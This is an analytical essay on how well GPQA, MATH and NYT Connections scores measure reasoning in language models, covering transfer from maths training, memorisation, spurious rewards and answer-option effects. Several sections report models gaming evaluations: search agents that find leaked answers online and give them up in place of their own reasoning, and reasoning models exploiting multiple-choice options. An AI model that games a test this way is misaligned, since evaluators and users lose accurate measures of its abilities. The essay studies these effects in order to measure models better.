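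R1's written reasoning suggests that its search went badly. It wrote "I give up" on 142 challenges. One of these required an eight-letter word of three syllables with an I in each syllable but no I sound. Hundreds of listeners found "daiquiri". R1 answered "queueing", which has only one I, after calling it a stretch. On 50 challenges it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing. Wu and colleagues also noticed that, past a certain length, models stopped producing new candidates and went back over old ones. Taking the best of ten attempts raised R1's accuracy to o1's, which again suggests that R1 could find many of the answers.

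This would explain why the gap doesn't appear on the other two tests. GPQA lists the right answer among four options, so the solver doesn't have to come up with it. MATH requires the solver to produce the answer, but its problems are close to the kind DeepSeek had trained R1 on. A Connections player has to think of the theme, and there is no standard method for finding it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat R1 on the radio puzzles but trailed it on Extended Connections, 33.6 to 38.6. In Wu and colleagues' test of the radio puzzles, Claude could reason for up to 32,000 tokens, and it overtook R1 only at around 16,000. Mazur's Connections entry for the model has a limit of 16,000. Claude may have lost to R1 on Connections partly because it ran out of tokens, which is a reason not to read too much into every reversal.

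The mismatch between GPQA and Connections recurred in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported a score of 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, higher than o1's, but Mazur measured 38.7 on Extended Connections, almost exactly R1's score. Other open-weights models have since done much better on Extended Connections. *GLM-5 Becomes Top Open-Weights Model on Extended NYT Connections Benchmark* reports 81.8 for GLM-5 and 78.3 for Kimi K2.5 Thinking.

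### Training on mathematics alone

All three scores rose with o1, but this doesn't show that training on mathematics makes a model better at science or word games. OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed o1's training data, which may have included science and word games. A better test is to train a model on mathematics only and see what else improves.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems, some of them from MATH. In one, the model learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, with any that ended in a wrong answer removed. In the other, it wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the final answer was right. The researchers then tested both versions on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks, and on tasks that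 need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions (IFEval) and answering questions in a conversation (CoQA).

| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.4% | 42.6% | 69.2% | 10.0% |
| After imitation | 85.0% | 55.9% | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 57.7% | 70.0% | 28.2% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both raised the GPQA score, one by 13 points and the other by 15, about half as much as they raised the MATH-500 score. The difference is three or four questions, too few to matter. The methods had very different effects on the other two tasks. Imitation badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, while reinforcement learning left it intact.

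To find out why, Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had shifted the model's probabilities for the next word. In a second imitation-trained model, which had learned from shorter solutions, the probabilities had shifted more than four times as far as in the reinforcement-learning model on MATH-500 problems, and about fifteen times as far on IFEval. When asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the model trained by imitating long solutions departed from the original model's most probable word 158 times, often to write things like "Wait" and "Hmm", compared with 14 times for the model trained by reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on text it has written itself, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's wording wherever the two differ.

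Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and report that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better. Their transfer index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead because a relative gain can be huge when the starting score is low. The original Qwen model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench, a test of planning, while all the trained versions scored above 65%. As a result, the version that imitated short solutions has an index of 742, against 80 for the version trained by reinforcement learning, even though it improved least in mathematics and did worse on GPQA.

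The model's sixfold gain in planning probably came from a change in how it answered, not from mathematics problems making it that much better at planning. The original model probably often failed to finish with an answer in the required form, and any training on problems with answers would have fixed that. The same fix could account for part of the gain on GPQA, but probably not most of it, since the original model already scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues found smaller gains on GPQA from training on mathematics alone, and their quiz showed that the models had not learned new scientific facts. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that some of what a model learns from mathematics carries over to science questions.

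Neither study tested Connections. The nearest evidence is from the radio puzzles, where R1 scored 36% and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek built it from, scored 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 18% to 45% when Wu and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. They conclude that reasoning trained on mathematics and programming carries over to words. Their experiment is less controlled than Huan and colleagues', because neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic has disclosed all its training data, which may have included wordplay.

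### One ability or several

The transfer results give some support to the view that reasoning is a single ability, since methods such as checking a step or dropping a bad idea are useful almost everywhere. But the models' rankings don't fit this view, which implies that a model that is good at one test should be good at the others, apart from differences in knowledge. Balachandran and colleagues gave the same reasoning models two tasks that need no specialist knowledge and, like Connections, require a search under constraints. One was 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. The other was to find a meeting time that suited everyone's availability, time zones and priorities.

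| Model | GPQA Diamond | 3SAT | Calendar | Connections, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76.7% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 70.8 |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 96.1% | 62.0% | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.0% | 81.3% | 79.2% | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 76.8% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 33.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.0% | 61.9% | 67.7% | 23.1 |

(The Connections scores are again Mazur's, with o3-mini at high effort.)

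The models rank in much the same order on the logic puzzle as on Connections. The two OpenAI models come first, then R1, then Claude and Gemini close together. This fits the idea that Connections depends heavily on search. But the calendar task also requires search, and Claude comes first on it and o3-mini last. A general skill at searching that o3-mini had and Claude lacked seems unlikely to explain both sets of results, though with five models, either pattern could be a coincidence.

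The developers' training priorities may be a better explanation. Anthropic had said that it was moving away from competition problems towards business tasks, and scheduling a meeting is a very typical business task. OpenAI's models had the opposite profile, and their reasoning did not help everywhere either. Understanding AI's reviewer gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a chess position in which White had just moved the queen to a square where either of two pawns could take it. GPT-4o recommended taking the queen, while o1-preview, the reasoning model, recommended using a different pawn to capture on an empty square.

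## 2025: tests for memorised and looked-up answers

The comparisons so far assume that the models worked out their answers. Contamination, where a model memorises answers in training or looks them up during the test, would raise scores without making the models better at new questions.

MATH is the most exposed of the three tests. Its problems come from contests that teachers and websites have discussed for decades, and the dataset includes worked solutions and a large training set. OpenAI's step labels also cover most of the original test problems, but not those in MATH-500.

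To prevent copying, GPQA's makers ask users not to post the questions online, and they distribute the test in a password-protected archive that web crawlers can't open. They also added a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove documents containing the test. But the password is public, so these measures depend on people's cooperation.

Websites publish the answers to Connections every day, but new puzzles keep coming out, so testers can use ones released after the model.

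### Finishing a problem from its opening words

To look for memorised problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut each MATH-500 problem short and had models continue the text. (This is a different team from the one that tested models on radio puzzles.) One problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", which could start many different questions. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed it exactly as in the original, with 2²⁴ being a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced an unrelated question about divisors.

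The table shows how often each model restored the missing text word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics.

| Test | Model | Given first 80% | Given first 60% | Given first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
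| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess from the first 80% of a problem. AIME problems often end with a stock request to add a numerator and a denominator, which probably explains most of the five problems that Qwen completed from the 2025 contest. Guessing the last 40% of a problem word for word is much harder. Qwen reproduced it for 273 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, but for none in the two tests that are newer than the model. The AIME results are the most convincing comparison because they come from the same contest one year apart.

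Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama only 2.4%. But this version of Llama was not trained to follow instructions and scored just 1.6% on complete problems, so the instruction-trained version is a better control. It got 43.6% of the complete problems right and 15.0% of the shortened ones, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen kept about three-quarters.

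A model that remembers a question but not its answer can restore the missing text and then solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on complete problems. At that rate on the restored problems alone, it would have answered about 39% of the whole set correctly, but it answered 53.6%. Remembered answers may account for some of the difference, but Qwen may also have restored other problems in slightly different words and then solved them.

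The newer Qwen3 base models have also memorised many of the problems, and the larger models have memorised more. Given the first 60% of each problem, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly restored the rest for 21.8% of MATH-500, the 8-billion model for 32.0% and the 14-billion model for 43.6%. Huan and colleagues used the 14-billion model in their experiment on training with mathematics alone, so some of its improvement on MATH-500 could be better recall. That recall would not explain why its GPQA score also rose.

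The instruction-trained versions of Qwen3 restored only 5% to 7% of the problems. This is weak evidence that they no longer had the rest memorised, because a model trained to answer questions tends to start answering instead of continuing the text. The method is therefore of limited use for commercial reasoning models.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Contamination may also help explain a strange result in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using either the usual rewards for correct answers or progressively worse substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

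| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 points |

Random rewards, which contain no information, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was largely specific to Qwen. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained only from correct rewards, and random rewards either had no effect on Llama or made it worse.

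Random rewards can change a model because the training method limits how far an update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The new probability normally has to stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. Within this range, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. Outside it, only pushes back towards the range remain.

Wu and colleagues work through two cases. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can reach either, so its probability has no overall tendency to rise or fall. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit matters, so on average the word becomes more likely. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives the same explanation.

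The two teams disagree about what random rewards strengthened in Qwen. Shao and colleagues think the rewards strengthened its tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, about 90% of its answers contained code. When Shao's team used prompts or a different reward to make Qwen write more code, its accuracy also rose. Wu and colleagues think that random rewards instead helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

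### What did the random rewards improve?

Much of the gain may have come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with problems in the official chat format, but 72.2% with plain text. Training with random rewards raised Shao and colleagues' model to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score on plain text. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several such studies on similar grounds, arguing that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt.

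This explains why the score could jump so easily, but not whether Qwen reached 70% by reasoning or by recalling answers. Wu and colleagues considered that Qwen might have memorised MATH-500, or that it might be so good at mathematics that even training with random rewards helps it. They argued that if the second explanation were true, random rewards should also work on new problems.

Wu and colleagues therefore had a program generate long arithmetic expressions from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions with five steps and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten steps. Few answers matched the key to the last decimal place, so the reward depended on how close the model came. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, it made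 small, unstable gains at five steps, which faded at ten. They concluded that contamination explains the MATH-500 result.

Their experiment does not fully support this. Long calculations with awkward decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The researchers themselves estimate that Qwen typically gives the numbers in its ten-step answers a probability of about 0.5, and at that probability random rewards have no effect. Random rewards would also have no effect on any other task where the model's answers have similar probabilities, whether or not the problems had leaked.

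In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, or about three problems. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's training data ended, weak and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. This supports the contamination explanation, though each contest has only 30 problems.

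Other results suggest that contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. Neither a habit of coding nor leaked competition problems can explain that. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the leaked problems found so far in Qwen's training data come only from sets used for testing, such as MATH-500, so Qwen was probably not being rewarded for memorised answers during the experiments.

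*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Such questions have no answers to remember, so the training must have changed how the model approached problems. It could still have made the model more likely to recall memorised answers during the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for an explanation of this kind, in which training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

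*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training limits. But it concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that a new training method works.

### Changing a problem so that the old method fails

A model can also memorise a method and use it where it doesn't apply. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version, usually with different numbers, could be solved by the original method. The hard version looked almost the same but needed a different and more difficult method. Both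 had new answers, so a model that recited the old answer would be wrong.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are sitting next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these are groups in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle of the group. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

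Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified that the three people had to be neighbours, treated the question as the original problem, and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, it answered correctly half the time. They attributed 30% of its mistakes to confusing the two problems.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
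| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-trained | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The first three are reasoning models, and they did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals. Remembered answers can't explain much of their score on the simple versions, because those answers were now wrong. An earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues also changed the numbers in MATH problems and found that models lost 58% to 80% of their original score. GPT-4 was the best model they tested. Huang and colleagues found no drops of that size in newer large models.

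MetaMath-13B, a small model, shows what memorisation looks like in this test. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On versions of those training problems with simple changes, it scored 7.3%. Llama 3.1 8B shows a milder form, scoring 45.1% on the original training problems and 24.4% on the original test problems. With simple changes, the gap between the two sets shrank from 21 points to 9. The three reasoning models did about equally well on original problems from both sets.

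Qwen lost 7 points, or about 20 of the 279 problems. This is probably the best available estimate of how much remembered answers add to such a model's MATH score, and it is far smaller than the share of problems that its base version could restore word for word. The estimate is rough because these were the hardest problems and chance could move the difference by several points. A remembered solution would also help with the simple versions, because the method stays the same.

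### Harder problems and misused methods

Every model did much worse on the hard versions. Most of this drop may have nothing to do with memory, because these problems are harder by design. Huang and colleagues didn't test people on them, so there is no way to tell how much lower a solver who had never seen MATH would score.

The researchers examined 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To make the causes easier to identify, they concentrated on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, meaning that the model used the original method or assumptions where these no longer applied. If the 40% holds for all 60 of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions, these mistakes lowered its score by about 9 points. Because the sample included only 20 of its errors, the true figure could plausibly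 be anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

In one of o1-mini's errors, the original problem asked for all the integers satisfying an equation, while the hard version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest. The model correctly found that 10 and 13 satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer, as the original question required. It made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts. This could also be careless reading, since people make the same kind of slip with familiar types of problem.

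Another experiment by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that knowing the original problem can mislead a model. They put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the new problem. This helped nearly all the models with the simple versions. With the hard versions, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, so most models improved by less than 5 points overall.

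These results make o1-mini's 94% on the original problems a less reliable guide to how it would do on problems that look familiar but need a new idea. The score was still deserved, because applying a known method to a problem it fits is a legitimate way to solve it, and schools teach mathematics largely that way.

### Connections puzzles that the model can't have seen

With Connections, testers can compare old and new puzzles without having to write any. Mazur reported each model's score on all 651 puzzles in Extended Connections and on the 100 newest. These are some of the results from April 2025:

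| Model | All puzzles | Newest 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.8 | 70.2 | −0.6 |
| o3-mini, high | 61.4 | 60.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 49.8 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.6 | 37.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 33.6 | 31.2 | −2.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 31.4 | 34.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 18.7 | 12.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.2 | 18.8 | +2.6 |

A model could score lower on the new puzzles because it had memorised old ones or because the new ones are harder. Mazur warns that the earliest puzzles were easier than those that followed.

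Comparing many models helps to separate the two explanations, because harder puzzles should lower every model's score, while memorisation should affect only models that had seen the older answers. Across the 46 models Mazur listed, the average score was only 0.8 points lower on the newest 100 puzzles, and 17 models did better on them, so these puzzles were probably about as hard as the rest.

GPT-4o's drop of 6.7 points stands out more, but it is tied for the largest of 46 differences, and some large differences will arise by chance when one sample has only 100 puzzles. Memorisation is also an unlikely cause. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for both GPT-4o and o1, and the newspaper had published little more than a hundred puzzles by then. Most of the "old" puzzles were therefore also new to these two models, unless OpenAI added them later in training. This makes the comparison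 a weak test of memorisation for them, but it also means o1 must have solved most of its puzzles without having seen the answers.

*LiveBench* (2024) instead replaces its questions regularly. Its Connections task allows a single attempt and compensates by using fewer words or groups in some questions, so its scores are not comparable with Mazur's. Loredo Lopez and colleagues also planned regular updates to their collection to guard against leaked answers.

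By 2025 some models scored so high on LiveBench's puzzles that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wondered whether the answers had leaked or the task had become too easy. For the *FlagEval Findings Report*, they collected 31 puzzles published on or after May 1, 2025, and gave each one to every model four times, using LiveBench's prompt.

OpenAI's o3 scored 91.1% and o4-mini 84.7%. The versions tested date from April 16, 2025, so their training data can't have included any of these puzzles. With 31 puzzles, the 95% interval for o3 is roughly 75% to 97%, and even the low end is far above what models scored a year earlier. LiveBench's update that June produced similar results. The task had become easy for the best models, and their scores could be explained without leaked answers.

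GPT-5 scored 94.4% at high reasoning effort, slightly better than o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the puzzles and their answers had appeared online. But at minimal effort it scored only 8.1% on the same puzzles. If it had memorised the groups, it should have written down many more of them without much reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 30 of the 31 puzzles in a single run, but the researchers warned that some of their test questions had by then been public for months.

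Memorisation therefore explains little if any of the OpenAI reasoning models' Connections scores. Other models scored much lower on the new puzzles, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 53.2% and an updated DeepSeek R1 at 50.0%. These scores aren't evidence that the three had memorised older puzzles, since R1 had trailed o1 by a similar margin on Mazur's full set.

### When the model finds the test online

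The non-experts who tried GPQA's questions in 2023 could search the whole web, but the questions weren't on it yet. A model with web access today might find the questions and their answers. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It affects only models that can search during the test, and most published GPQA scores come from models that can't.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) examined what search agents retrieved while answering questions from GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with the answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%.

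Losing access to the copies would have little effect on an agent's GPQA score. If the figures hold for GPQA Diamond, about 6 of its 198 questions are affected, and the agent would get about one fewer right. The effect could be larger on other tests. The conference version of the paper reports a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking one website also doesn't remove the copies on other sites.

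Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore looked for leaks anywhere on the web. They distinguished three kinds, which they detected in different ways:

- A search result points to a page about the test. The researchers checked the web addresses for the names of datasets and exam sites.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question or its source, but not the answer. They measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question.
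- The agent opens a page that reveals the answer. They had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge this. On one test where people had also labelled the results, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

The researchers tested the agent on medical questions, not GPQA. For MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. After finding one, it usually abandoned its own reasoning and gave the leaked answer. It found a smaller share of the answers to newer tests, including only three for the 149 questions taken from Humanity's Last Exam.

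Wang and colleagues nevertheless estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no suspicious address turned up (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful because on MedQA, another medical test, the agent did better on the questions without suspicious addresses. Also, three leaked answers out of 149 can directly add at most about 2 points.

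GPQA is probably closer to Humanity's Last Exam than to the medical sets, because its makers discouraged copying and its questions don't come from public exams. If so, an agent's GPQA score might be a point or two too high.

It is harder to set an upper limit on how much models have learned about GPQA during training. OpenAI's models scored higher on GPQA Diamond with more reasoning effort, which is some indirect evidence that they had not simply memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them should have needed little extra thinking, though longer thinking might also have helped it remember.

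The FlagEval researchers also collected 41 college-level questions, most of them not multiple-choice and many from courses taught in spring 2025. GPT-5 scored 40.9% at minimal reasoning effort and 75.6% at high effort. The questions are too different from GPQA's for the scores to be comparable, but the results show that reasoning brings large gains on academic questions that are unlikely to have been in the training data. Memorisation is therefore not needed to explain why reasoning models overtook ordinary ones on GPQA.

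This evidence mostly concerns models from 2024 and 2025. Later models have had more opportunities to train on copies or discussions of GPQA's questions, which had been available for three years by late 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) warns that contamination worsened sharply within a month and now extends to base models. Each Diamond question is worth half a point, so a few memorised answers could change which model is at the top of the GPQA ranking.

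## 2025: what each answer format lets a model get right without solving the problem

A model that has never seen a test can still get some answers right without solving the questions, either by guessing or by using help that the answer format provides. The three tests differ greatly in how many correct answers each method yields.

### Guessing floors

A random guess is right a quarter of the time on GPQA but almost never on MATH. The AIME problems in MATH have whole-number answers below 1,000, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance, and many other MATH answers are fractions or algebraic expressions. A model that answered 2 to every MATH problem would still occasionally be right.

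A Connections grid has 2,627,625 possible solutions. A solver filling the groups one at a time has 1,820 ways to choose four words from sixteen, 495 ways to choose four from the remaining twelve, and 70 ways to choose four from the remaining eight, which leaves four words for the last group. Multiplying these numbers gives 63,063,000, but that counts every solution 24 times, once for each order in which the solver could pick the same four groups, so the product must be divided by 24.

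A solver who already has one group has far fewer possibilities left. The same method gives 495 × 70 / 6 = 5,775 ways to divide the remaining twelve words.

Only on GPQA is the floor high enough to affect how one should read a score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score *s* will be *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) on average, so

> *k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75

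| Who answered | Score | Known share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web, 2023 | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| Best models, 2026 | 96% | 95% |

The correction widens the gap between any two models' scores by a third but never changes their order. It matters most for low scores. If the formula is right, the non-experts knew only about one answer in eight.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two options on every question, and then guesses between the other two, will score 50%. The formula then gives a known share of one third, although the model knows none of the answers. The formula can also underestimate what a model knows, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. In the invented question about *E. coli*, a solver who knows only the standard laboratory method will choose IPTG every time.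 On a test full of such questions, this solver would score 0%, and the formula would give a known share of minus one third.

The formula also assumes that the model answers every question. *D-COT* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 43.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but 31% of the model's replies contained no answer the marking program could find. If those replies were scored at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the total would rise to 50.8%. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off so many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies that 103 of the 198 had no readable answer. The model got 86% of the other questions right, but its overall score was only 41%. After a second round for the unfinished questions, its score was 81%.

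Marking programs can also score complete replies incorrectly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that a program that looked for the first letter in a reply gave wordy models the wrong scores. Across several benchmarks, its scores were off by 5 points on average, and by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

### How options help a solver

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's gain, about 2.88 joules per kelvin. That value was not among the options, so the model chose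 the nearest one, 3.2.

Choosing the nearest option didn't help here, but it would have corrected a small arithmetic error by a model that used the right method. The correct answer, 0, was also the only option without a unit, so a solver who picked the odd one out would have been right without knowing any physics.

A list of options can also show a model that it has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they started again or examined the options one by one. A model that makes the same mistake on a MATH problem has no list to check against. Options also let a solver work backwards, since testing four values against a condition may be easier than deriving the right one.

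Even the order of the options affects scores. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) moved the correct answers of GPQA Diamond to different positions and changed the order of the options. Most of the resulting score changes were larger than 5 points, and models did best when the correct answer came first. GPQA has no official order, so two testers who shuffle the options differently may get different scores.

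Several teams tested how much the answer options reveal by showing models the options without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this with 12 models on three tests, including SuperGPQA. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning improved the models' scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, but it helped more often when they could see the question.

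Balepur and colleagues then read the models' reasoning. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to work out the question on ARC and answered correctly, they had reconstructed the original 83% of the time. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question doesn't always mean a test is flawed, because it can take real knowledge to infer the question from four options.

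That is a fair defence of the models but a weaker defence of the GPQA score, which is supposed to show that a model can answer a hard science question, not that it can skilfully guess what the question might have been.

The makers of GPQA took steps to avoid clues to the answer in the options, but some later tests contain them. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 34% on SuperGPQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Language models helped write both tests, and they suspect that this makes the wrong options easier to spot.

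### Do reasoning models gain more from options?

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and a multiple-choice version of MATH. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to produce the answer themselves. Nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers raised the free-response scores to offset the benefit of random guessing. Reasoning models generally gained more from seeing the options than other models did. Reaching a wrong result and picking the option nearest to it explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model needed the options to answer correctly.

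These figures are for the whole suite, and GPQA's 198 questions are a tiny part of it. Strict marking of free answers may also account for some of the gap, since a model choosing from a list can't lose points over rounding. The program that checked free answers rounded the correct answer to the precision the model had used, then required an exact match, so it marked 0.667 wrong if the key listed 0.67.

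Answer options can raise a model's score by letting it guess or by letting it recognise the right answer. *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* (Toh, Chia and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on the same visual puzzles with and without options. On clock puzzles, GPT-4o scored 3% without options and 33% with them, close to the score expected from guessing. The reasoning model o1 could usually recognise the right answer but rarely produce it, scoring 83% with options and 6% without.

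Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" makes elimination less useful, because the model has to reject every other option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% after this change. Raman and colleagues found smaller drops, of 2 to 15 points, when reasoning models worked out an answer before seeing a list that sometimes lacked it. They also found that ordinary models' multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their accuracy without options if the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Testers can't easily impose this order on reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear.

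### GPQA with its options removed

Many GPQA questions make little sense without the options, which often show how specific the answer should be. Two of Chandak's team reviewed all 198 Diamond questions, spending about five minutes on each, and judged that 126 were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one right answer. They then gave models the questions alone and had another language model compare each reply with the correct option, a method they call answer matching.

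On these 126 questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested reached 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings, while Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped. Chandak and colleagues suggest the models that rose had been optimised for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

Chen repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models and a panel of five language models as judges, none of which judged its own answers. Across 11 models, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

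Correcting for guessing lowers the average score from 66% to 55%, so blind guessing could account for 11 of the 15 points that the models lost. It lowers the best score only from 91% to 88%, which leaves 11 points of that model's loss unexplained. The best model rarely needs to guess, so it probably lost most of its points for other reasons. Without options, it could no longer catch a mistake by seeing that its answer wasn't listed, and the judges may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the key.

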